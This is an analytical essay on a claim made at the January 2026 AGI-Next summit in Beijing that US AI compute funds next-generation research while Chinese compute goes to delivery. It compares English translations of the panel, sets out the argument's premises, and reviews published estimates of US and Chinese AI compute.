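# The AGI-Next claim that US computing power funds risky AI research while China's goes to products

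## What the speakers said at AGI-Next in January 2026

AGI-Next was an artificial intelligence summit held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. A foundation model laboratory at Tsinghua University initiated it, and Zhipu, a Beijing company that builds large language models, co-hosted it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for systems that could match people at most intellectual work. Senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent gave talks, and a panel then discussed where Chinese AI was heading.

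The panel's last question was how likely it is that the world's leading AI company will be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, replied that American laboratories have far more computing power than Chinese ones and put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of AI. Chinese teams, Lin said, use up most of theirs on delivery, the work they owe to customers and product teams. Other panelists spoke of researchers who prefer safe problems and of the gap between Chinese and American models. These remarks do not form a single diagnosis, because they came from several people with different employers and do not all support one another.

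There are two English versions of the discussion. The longer one, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), translates a Chinese transcript posted by the technology account Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心) and cuts the 40-page original by about half. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) covers only the panel. It includes some exchanges that ChinaTalk left out but often condenses answers. The two versions conflict in a few places that affect what Lin and the others can fairly be said to have claimed.

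### The technical terms

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing power from AI chips. A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Setting these numbers requires compute, and so does using them afterwards.

Setting a model's parameters begins with pretraining. The network is given a very large body of text and predicts what comes next at each point. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next ones slightly better. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the panel that training data had grown from about 10 terabytes to 30 and might reach 100, but he doubted that the increase to 100 would be worth it.

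Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Tang's talk included an example. After Zhipu released its model GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users asked it to write a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single instruction, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu's team then collected many programming environments in which a computer can check whether code works, and trained the model against those checks.

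Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. It can use the same chips as training and experiments, so a busy service can leave researchers short of computing power. Lin described a shortage in his own talk. In its early days, the Qwen team did not have enough computing power to run every pretraining experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tried ideas out on one with 1.8 billion. The team later released the smaller model to the public because a junior colleague pointed out that many graduate students also lacked the computing power to experiment on the larger one.

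That release made it an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi all have open-weight versions, whereas the leading American companies mostly don't release their weights. A company can also offer a model before releasing its weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a paid online service and promised to publish the full weights by 4 November 2026.

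The most important term in the forecasts is "paradigm", a general method that opens a new line of progress. Li Guangmi, who moderated the panel, counted two so far, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and credited OpenAI with driving both. Li also said that the field might already have achieved 70 or 80 percent of the gains possible from pretraining, a figure that ChinaTalk's translators advise against reading literally. An essay on the Chinese portal NetEase gives an example of how a paradigm spreads. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its model o1 to "think before it answers", and the Chinese company DeepSeek then showed with its R1 model that others could reproduce that kind of training.

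Nobody on the panel could say for certain what the third paradigm would be, but their candidates overlapped. Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Lin both pointed to autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving from its own experience. Yao said everyone in Silicon Valley was talking about it, but everyone meant something different. Yao thought it had already begun in a small way, because the coding tool Cursor was retraining on its users' data every few hours. Tang listed continual learning, memory, and models that combine text with images and sound. Lin also cautioned, according to Geopolitechs alone, that reinforcement learning was still young and that nobody had yet given it all the compute it could use. "Next-generation research" could therefore include a good deal of work on reinforcement learning as well as the search for a new method.

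### The panelists and their employers

Lin headed the Qwen team at Alibaba, a very large company. Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power, backs Qwen, and Lin told the summit that much of the team's work relates closely to Alibaba Cloud's customers. The team also builds embeddings for these customers, which turn text into numbers that a search system can compare, and guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Phone makers had asked for a model of 3 or 4 billion parameters because 7 billion was too big and 1.8 billion too small, and the team made one. Lin therefore knew the demands of delivery first-hand but, as a research lead, was also necessarily making a case for more compute by saying that it was short.

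Yao had worked at OpenAI and had recently moved to Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. According to Geopolitechs, this was Yao's first public appearance in the new post, and Yao joined by video link or telephone. Tencent's strength is in consumer products, and Yao planned to build on it by giving the model more context about the person asking and making Tencent's own staff the first users of its coding tools.

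Tang had the most varied interests of the four. Tang founded Zhipu, is its chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, and had convened the summit. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and ChinaTalk describes it as a company that focuses on state customers, so it stood to gain from the government help Tang asked for. But Tang also said that American rivals may be pulling away, a statement from which the founder of a newly listed company has little to gain.

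Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, works on federated learning, which lets several institutions train a model together without pooling their data. Yang Qiang had less at stake in the contest between large laboratories and said less about it. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, gave a talk but did not sit on the panel. Among Chinese companies, Yao singled out DeepSeek for caring less about rankings than about what is right to build, but DeepSeek did not attend.

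### Lin's claim about compute

In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin said that American compute "may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude", meaning the US may have ten to a hundred times as much as China. Lin also said that at OpenAI and elsewhere, "a huge amount of their compute is invested into next-generation research", while on the Chinese side "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

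Lin ran the Qwen team and could see directly where its chips went, but was describing OpenAI from outside and marked that statement as an impression with the words "what I see". The impression may have been fairly recent, since Lin had just returned from the San Francisco Bay Area and mentioned conversations with American companies that sell access to models. Lin gave no figure for how much of any company's compute went to research. Yao, the only panelist who had worked at OpenAI, did not describe in either English version how the company divides its compute.

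Lin's sentence also compares an amount of American computing power with a proportion of Chinese computing power. If one laboratory had fifty times as many chips as another and gave a tenth of them to next-generation research, that tenth would be five times the smaller laboratory's entire stock. Lin's sentence would then be true even if the smaller laboratory also gave a tenth of its chips to such research. The sentence does not imply that American companies give a larger share of their computing power to research, though listeners can easily hear it that way.

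It is also unclear whom Lin meant by "we". Lin compared American compute with "ours", meaning China's, but when Lin said that delivery takes most of "our" compute, that could have meant Chinese laboratories in general, Alibaba, or only the Qwen team, which Lin was best placed to know about. A company that sells cloud computing to many customers may also have more delivery work than a small laboratory that sells little, so what is true of Qwen may not be true of DeepSeek.

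Geopolitechs gives a stronger version of the same passage. It states the American lead as fact, without the "may", and describes the Chinese teams as "barely keeping up with daily delivery". "Daily" suggests running a service, while ChinaTalk's "delivery requirements" sounds more like a list of promised items, which might include new models that the team must train for a customer or another department. Both phrases probably translate *jiaofu* (交付), the ordinary business term for supplying what one has promised. If so, the word covers either reading, and "inference" would be too narrow a translation.

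Tang later took up Lin's remark, but the two versions differ on whether Tang described a shortage of researchers' time or of compute. In ChinaTalk's version, Tang said that Lin was personally still busy with delivery work, and hoped for an environment in which clever people who take risks have more time for real innovation. In Geopolitechs' version, Tang said that delivery work ties up compute, and wanted institutions to "reduce delivery burdens". More chips would relieve only a shortage of compute, so Tang's remark is weak support for Lin's claim about compute until someone resolves the discrepancy by checking the Chinese transcript.

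In the same answer, Lin suggested that scarcity can push people to innovate, and pointed to investors' attitudes to risk as a factor besides compute. Wealthy Americans had put money into early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, Lin said, and wealthy people in China would not have done so because they prefer safe things. Lin was more positive about the young researchers on the Qwen team, some of them born after 2000, and found them increasingly willing to take risks.

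### What Yao and Tang added

Yao made the remark about researchers who avoid risk when Li asked how research culture in Chinese laboratories differs from that at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yao said people in China still prefer safer problems, and gave pretraining as an example. It is technically very hard, but everyone knows it can be done, so a Chinese team can expect to work it out within months. Nobody knows how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning, or whether they are possible, and Yao saw much less willingness to try them.

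Yao offered this as a separate point from compute, and in one respect it conflicts with Lin's. Yao said that once a paradigm exists, Chinese teams can use very few chips very efficiently and do better with it locally. But the country may lack enough people who will bet on something unproven, which Yao attributed to the economic and business environment as well as to culture. If Yao is right, a Chinese laboratory that received ten times as many chips might use them to do proven things at greater scale, whereas Lin's account suggests it would explore more. Both could be partly right, since researchers who have never had spare chips have had little opportunity to develop an interest in risky research.

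Yao qualified the national contrast, saying that American laboratories may differ from one another more than they differ from Chinese ones. Yao also attributed some of the gap to timing, since OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese teams in 2023. Li, the moderator, had similarly suggested earlier that companies that still had to catch up in general ability may have given exploration lower priority.

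In his best-known remark, Tang warned the audience against concluding from the success of Chinese open-weight models in 2025 that China had overtaken the United States. Most American models are closed, so success among open ones proves less than it appears to. In ChinaTalk's translation, Tang said the real answer is probably that "our gap might still be widening". Geopolitechs quotes a milder statement, that the gap "may not have narrowed". ChinaTalk's translation has a similar statement one sentence later, so Geopolitechs may have quoted only the milder part of the passage. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), a news report on the summit, gives some support to the stronger statement, reporting that speakers thought the gap was wide and could grow.

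Lin's claim about research compute would explain a widening gap, but so would American companies training larger models, having better data, or hiding more of what they had. Tang did not attribute the widening to how either country divides its chips.

Press commentary distinguished less carefully between the speakers. According to a commentary on the investment platform Longport, China most lacks tolerance for uncertainty, and overtaking the United States depends on stepping away from the "pressure of deterministic delivery" to put resources into paradigms that may fail. This combines Lin's complaint about delivery with Yao's complaint about caution and treats both as a single choice that companies could make differently if they dared, although Lin had described something closer to a constraint.

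### The forecasts

Yao answered Li's closing question first, saying the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years was "actually quite high". Geopolitechs renders this as "highly likely", which is probably slightly too strong. Yao argued that whenever someone discovers a method, Chinese teams replicate it very quickly and often improve on it in particular areas, as China did in manufacturing and electric vehicles. But Yao said China would need better lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), stronger software for those chips, a better market among business customers, and more people willing to take large risks.

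Lin called it a dangerous question and, when Li pressed for a number, said 20 percent. Lin described even that as very optimistic, given how much history counts in the Americans' favour. Lin's first reason for the low forecast was the comparison of compute, which included the claim about research and delivery. In an exchange that only Geopolitechs prints, Li also asked whether Lin was afraid that the compute gap would grow. Lin replied that people in this field can't let themselves be afraid, and that not being the best in the world would be all right as long as the models solved real problems.

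Neither Yang nor Tang gave a number. Yang recalled that the internet also began in the United States, and that China caught up quickly and produced WeChat. Yang was more hopeful about consumer products than about sales to businesses. Tang acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company labs, but placed some hope in the generation born since 1990.

Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked Yao alone which company in the world was most likely to lead a new paradigm if one emerged in 2027. Yao said it was probably still OpenAI, even though commercial pressure had somewhat weakened the company's ability to invent.

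Yao's answers are compatible because they concern different events at different dates, and reading only one of them gives the wrong impression of Yao's view. Yao named OpenAI as the most likely single company, but in a crowded field its chance may still be well under 50%. A company could also become the world leader around 2030 with a method that someone else introduced in 2027. This is roughly the route Yao described for China, which would follow quickly and then improve on the original. Yao nonetheless called leading a new paradigm perhaps the core problem that China still has to solve.

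Tang expected the new paradigm sooner and was sure it would arrive in 2026. One of Tang's reasons was that universities, which had almost no AI chips a year or two earlier, now had enough to take part. Another was that enlarging models had become so expensive relative to the gains that people had a strong motive to look for something else. Tang hoped Zhipu would find the new paradigm but acknowledged that it might not.

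## What "risky research" and "delivery" mean, and how the argument runs

Lin called American research "next-generation" in ChinaTalk's translation, not "risky". Yao used "risky" for the bets people are willing to make. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), a commentary on Longport, merged Lin's complaint with Yao's. It described the United States as putting compute into "high-risk explorations" and China as putting more of its own into "delivery and productization". It also gave the US a lead of "several orders of magnitude" in basic research, whereas Lin had spoken of one or two orders of magnitude in total compute. It presented Lin's 20 percent as the chance that China leads a new paradigm, although Li had asked about the world's leading company.

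Anyone who wants to test the claim therefore has to decide first what counts as exploratory research and what counts as delivery.

### Five uses of compute

A company that builds large models uses its chips mainly for inference and for making models, which is called development compute. The best-known part of development is the final training run, which produces the version that the company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) explain that before this run companies try out ideas at various sizes, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. They estimated that final runs took only a minority of development spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Zhipu and MiniMax.

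In scaling experiments, a team prepares for the final run by training several small models with the same recipe, measuring how performance improves with size, and extrapolating to judge whether a large run is likely to be worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining the reason in a podcast interview: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". In data generation, existing models write text, solve problems or grade answers so that a new model can learn from the results.

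Exploratory research tests ideas that nobody yet knows will work. Tang set it apart in his summit talk by contrasting "scaling the known", which means constantly adding data, with "scaling the unknown", the paradigms nobody has discovered. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, drew nearly the same distinction in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). Chen said OpenAI's groups for pretraining, reinforcement learning and post-training work both on scaling the "main line" and on new bets that might change how well models scale.

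Watching the chips isn't enough to sort the work into these five kinds, because the same operation serves several purposes. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Research can also consist of running a finished model, so it would be a mistake to count all running time as delivery. Alibaba announced in a September 2026 press release (LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, 2026) that its model Qwen3.8-Max had spent a month running experiments on its own training without human help. The model completed 33 cycles, and its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45.

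The final training run is also becoming harder to identify. In *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, Muppidi reports that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, described the company's models as essentially in constant training. OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point. If it no longer does, the line between finishing one model and starting the next is partly a convention.

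A company can devote most of its chips to development and still take few risks. Epoch AI notes that the experiments before a final run are commonly called "derisking runs". Their purpose is to make an expensive step safer. Chen said in another podcast, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), that OpenAI puts more compute into exploration than into training the finished model. This seems to support Lin, but Chen compared exploration only with the final training and did not say whether exploration includes scaling experiments on established methods. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty with press reports of what OpenAI spent on "training" and "research" compute in 2024. It did not know how OpenAI tells the two apart, so it added them together.

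### Hard cases

Training a larger version of a known model can be a financial risk. Tang warned that a company might spend one or two billion on further scaling and get very little for it. Yao, however, said that steadily enlarging models involves little radical innovation. Yao uses "risk" to mean not knowing whether something can be done, and in that sense the training run is safe whatever it costs. Some of the preparation may still be exploratory, because scaling has repeatedly run into bottlenecks and, by Chen's account, getting past them sometimes took a new research insight. The size of the final run is a poor guide to how much of the work was exploratory. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably more for GPT-5 as a whole, including experiments.

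A failed long-memory experiment is exploratory, since long-term memory was one of Yao's examples of an unproven problem. Outsiders can overlook such an experiment because it yields no product, or they may mistake it for waste. Lin remarked that the rich sometimes seem to waste chips by "training many things that turn out not to be useful", but a healthy programme of risky research would look the same to outsiders. Lin's team has also tried memory, often with disappointing results. However, the system Lin described recalled past events and kept using the user's name, which sounds closer to a product feature than to the open problem Yao had in mind. A project with "memory" in its title could therefore be either risky research or delivery.

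Training a custom model for a cloud customer is both technical development and commercial delivery. Lin described business customers who wanted to fine-tune a model themselves and asked how much general data to mix with their own, which was often poor. (The machine translation in Wallstreetcn reads "SSDs", almost certainly an error for SFT, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.) Lin said reinforcement learning has made such requests easier to meet because a small set of questions without answers is now enough to train on. Lin also said the model that phone makers had requested was easy to build. Both jobs use training compute without testing an unproven idea.

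If Lin's "delivery" includes work like this, inference figures alone will understate it. Geopolitechs' introduction to the panel supports this broad reading, since it describes Chinese compute as "mostly used to deliver on current projects". The understatement may be small, though. Denain and Wu left unreleased customer models out of their estimates and doubted that this mattered much, partly because such models probably need only a little extra training on top of a released one. But they did not study Alibaba, whose cloud customers are unusually varied.

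A reasoning method that becomes a product within months is the hardest case to classify, because it changes category during development. Chen told Latent Space that when OpenAI began the work that led to o1, people inside the company asked why they should do something new "when you have a machine that works". The work was exploratory at that stage. Once the method worked, the researchers were scaling a known technique, and once o1 was on sale, running it was inference. If all of this happened within one financial year, the company's accounts might not separate the stages.

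The most workable rule is to classify compute by what the people using it knew at the time. Under this rule, reasoning was a riskier project for OpenAI than for a company that started work on it after o1's release, knowing it could be done. The rule is hard to apply from outside, and perhaps also inside Qwen, since Lin wants researchers to carry their ideas through into products. According to Geopolitechs, he approvingly quoted the phrase "researcher is product" from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

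### The premises

The argument that leads from Lin's remarks to a forecast has five premises:

1. The United States has far more AI compute than China.
2. American laboratories give much of their compute to exploratory research.
3. Chinese laboratories give most of theirs to delivery.
4. Compute spent on exploratory research raises the chance of finding the next paradigm.
5. Whoever finds a paradigm goes on to lead.

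If all five hold, the world's leading AI company in three to five years is more likely to be American than Chinese.

Lin stated the first three premises, with "next-generation" in place of "exploratory". The forecast also needs the two Lin left unstated, that research compute helps people make discoveries (premise 4) and that discoveries bring leadership (premise 5). Without both, how two countries use their chips has no bearing on who will lead. Lin had some doubts about premise 4, saying that a poor laboratory has to tune its algorithms and hardware together, while a rich one has little incentive to. Yao's optimism about China rests on fast copying and depends on denying premise 5.

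Premises 2 and 3 get most of the attention because they seem to reveal something about each country's character, but the forecast may not depend on them.

### Totals and shares

Let C be a country's total AI compute and s the share of it that goes to exploratory research. The country's research compute is C × s, and the ratio between the two countries is

(C of the US ÷ C of China) × (s of the US ÷ s of China).

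Suppose the US has 100 units of compute and uses 60 percent for exploratory research, while China has 10 units and uses 20 percent. With these invented numbers, the US has 60 units of research compute and China has 2, a ratio of 30 to 1. The difference in total compute contributes a factor of 10, and the difference in the share used for research contributes a factor of 3. The table varies the shares and keeps the totals fixed.

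| Invented case | US research compute | Chinese research compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gives 60%, China 20% | 60 | 2 | 30 to 1 |
| Both give 20% | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
| US gives 60%, China 100% | 60 | 10 | 6 to 1 |

If both countries give the same share of their computing power to risky research, the US leads by 10 to 1, whatever that share is. So if premise 1 is true by a wide enough margin, premises 4 and 5 can support the forecast even if the two countries have the same priorities. Wallstreetcn advises Chinese companies to dare to step away from delivery. In the last row, Chinese laboratories stop serving customers altogether, which cuts the American lead to a fifth of its former size but still leaves them far behind.

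The difference in shares could matter more than the difference in totals only if exploratory research took a very small share of Chinese compute. With an American share of 60 percent and a tenfold gap in totals, the Chinese share would have to be below 6 percent. That is consistent with Lin's words, because if delivery took 90 percent of a laboratory's compute and ordinary model development took half of the remainder, 5 percent would be left for exploratory research.

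The formula also works only if the total and the share describe the same organisations. A national total includes chips at many companies that do no frontier research, so multiplying it by OpenAI's research share would greatly overstate the US figure. Comparing the best-equipped laboratory in each country avoids this problem and may be more relevant, since a discovery is likely to come from one laboratory.

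### Which premises accounts can test

Premise 1 is mainly a matter of counting chips, and company accounts can help by showing how much firms spend on them.

For premises 2 and 3, company accounts can at best separate development from inference. Epoch AI separated them for MiniMax and Zhipu using documents the companies published before listing their shares, and more speculatively for Anthropic using press reports. Its breakdown has no line for exploratory research. A headline figure can be even less informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a single sum from Anthropic's filing to go public. The research firm Sacra notes that this type of expense includes spending beyond serving customers, so nobody can work out a research share from that sum alone.

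An analyst can also estimate the cost of the final training runs and subtract it from development spending. The remainder is only an upper limit for exploratory research, because it also includes scaling experiments, data generation and unreleased models. It also measures money rather than computation, and Denain and Wu point out that research tends to get less computation per dollar than a final run, because chips stand idle between experiments and while people fix failed jobs.

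Treating all development compute as exploratory could distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose the 60 and 20 percent in the example were the shares of compute spent on all development. If American laboratories spent a quarter of their development compute on exploration and Chinese ones spent half, the ratio would be 15 to 1 instead of 30 to 1. But Denain and Wu also argue that companies behind the frontier should in theory be able to skip much of the experimenting, because they can learn from the leaders what works. If Chinese laboratories do this, the true ratio could be above 30 to 1.

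Premises 4 and 5 cannot be tested from accounts. Testing premise 4 requires data on how much compute past discoveries took, including failed attempts, and premise 5 requires data on how long the discoverers stayed ahead.

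## How much compute each country has

Public estimates suggest that the United States has roughly 7 times as much compute as China, which is below Lin's range of 10 to 100 times. The gap in new chips is within that range, and the gap between individual laboratories probably is too. Lin spoke in January 2026, so figures for the end of 2025 are the fairest test of Lin's estimate.

### The H100-equivalent

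Companies own many kinds of AI chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents to add them up. The H100 is a chip that the American designer Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak speed by the H100's, usually measured in operations per second on 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies, uses this method. By its figures, the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, equals about 0.15 of an H100, Huawei's Ascend 910C about 0.77, and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2.5.

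Peak speed is how fast a chip computes when it never waits for data, but in practice chips often wait. A chip running a language model reads billions of parameters from memory and does only a little arithmetic with each, so its memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply data, often matters more than its peak speed. The H20 has slow arithmetic but a lot of bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each one counted as a whole H100, ChinaTalk's total for China would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

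Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. If the links between them are slow, the chips stand idle, and adding more helps less and less. Nick Corvino, in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, with the newest tightly connected in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, most of them weak. Corvino argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading models. Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them at high speed. Its current system connects 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans one with 8,192. Epoch AI thinks this is arguably where Huawei competes best, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the larger system works.

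Software matters as well. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, are more than a decade older than Huawei's, CANN. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often find CANN unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

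It is hard to say how large the correction should be. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, against 77 percent on paper. Applying the same discount to every Chinese-made chip would take only about 0.2 million off China's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But the loss could be much greater when thousands of chips work together, and that test is a poor guide to how they would perform. Counting in H100-equivalents probably overstates China's capacity for training and may understate its capacity for inference.

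### Counting China's compute

ChinaTalk added up four sources of compute. The ranges are those within which it was 90 percent confident that the true figure lies.

| Source | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
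| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips are the most reliable because they come largely from what the sellers have published. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the Chinese-made total, and Alibaba's chip division, the next largest, for about 70,000. ChinaTalk had to use simulation to estimate smuggling in 2025 and overseas rental. A program picks a random value for each unknown quantity, within limits the analyst thinks reasonable, and adds up the results. It repeats this many thousands of times to show how widely the totals vary. The estimates depend heavily on those limits. News of a single smuggling case raised the central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

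A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models. ChinaTalk later summed up the two results as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. Their agreement is encouraging, but the uncertainties are so wide that it could be partly luck. ChinaTalk was confident only that its figure was right to within an order of magnitude, and an error that large could match the difference the claim describes, which is one or two orders of magnitude.

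A reader of the first article pointed to a possible official figure in a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) An H100 performs about one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic. If the speech's figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, China had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside the country.

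#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch estimated both how many chips were diverted from the legal supply chain and how many were resold in China. The two numbers should be about the same, since every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

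Epoch estimated diversion by first adding up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these came from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the estimate to about 530,000. Epoch put resale at about 700,000 by multiplying the estimated number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles.

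The result depends most on the detection rate. Epoch thought that investigators had probably caught about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That method is reasonable, but it still produces a guess. The documented cases alone suggest that leaving smuggling out of a count would be a serious mistake.

#### Chips rented overseas

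Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, for example by renting time in a Malaysian data centre. ChinaTalk called this rented compute the most uncertain part of its count. It started with known or reported projects, including one in the Malaysian state of Johor involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. It also asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

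ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese laboratories could use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that the delays should not matter much. This seems right, because the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre, and the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and data and collect results. The reader thought that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a more likely obstacle. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and that, according to an export lawyer, this may have happened outside China. Any comparison of what laboratories can do should therefore include rented compute.

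### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement between published estimates of each country's compute comes from how they assign chips to countries. If an American cloud company owns an Nvidia chip in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, the chip is American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen is Chinese by all three measures, but an analyst who relies on company accounts may assign it to another country.

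Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 count of AI compute by location, based on customs records and domestic production. Of all AI compute since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The gap looks twice as wide when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch's related estimates put the combined share of five American companies at 71 percent: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, and the database behind it, Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, covers no Chinese designer except Huawei. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world total. Adding them to the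 Chinese share lowers the ratio between the American and Chinese shares from about 14 to 1 to between 8 and 9 to 1.

Counting chips by who uses them narrows the gap further, because China's total then includes the chips it rents. ChinaTalk's figure for China, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is about 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Even if American companies used all the rest, which they don't, their lead would be about 6 to 1.

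| Basis of the count | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, without smuggled chips | 71% or more | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| Location | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Use | 86% at most | about 14% | 6 to 1 at most |

These counts are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip numbers from Epoch. An error in Epoch's data would affect them all. Counting the data centres that analysts can identify provides a partial check, but this works badly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures from this method as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and cover few of the country's data centres.

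Lin seemed to be comparing national totals. If so, the lower end of Lin's range, 10 to 1, is a little too high but within the margin of error. The count by use could also reach 10 to 1 if China had only 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The upper end of Lin's range, 100 to 1, is far too high. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's compute, that ratio would leave China with fewer than 150,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what it has imported legally.

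Premise 1, that the United States has far more AI compute than China, is true at the national level, but the gap is smaller than Lin suggested. If both countries used the same share of their compute for research, the American lead in research compute would also be about 7 to 1.

### Single laboratories

Comparing laboratories may be closer to what Lin meant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American-owned developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it.

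| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this figure and the power that Nvidia's servers draw. In Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You got a broadly similar answer by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are less certain, because Google and Meta also use their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and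 advertisements to show people.

OpenAI alone had about 60 percent as much compute as ChinaTalk counted for all of China, and nearly as much as all the chips inside the country. The five laboratories together had more than twice China's total. If anything, these comparisons understate the American lead, because OpenAI's figure covers working data centres while ChinaTalk's includes chips that buyers may not have installed yet. Epoch AI thinks only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running.

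There is no equally good estimate for any Chinese laboratory. Epoch puts all Chinese owners into a single category. OpenAI would have 10 to 100 times as much compute as a Chinese laboratory, the range Lin gave, if that laboratory had between about 17,000 and 174,000 H100-equivalents. The larger figure is about 6 percent of China's total.

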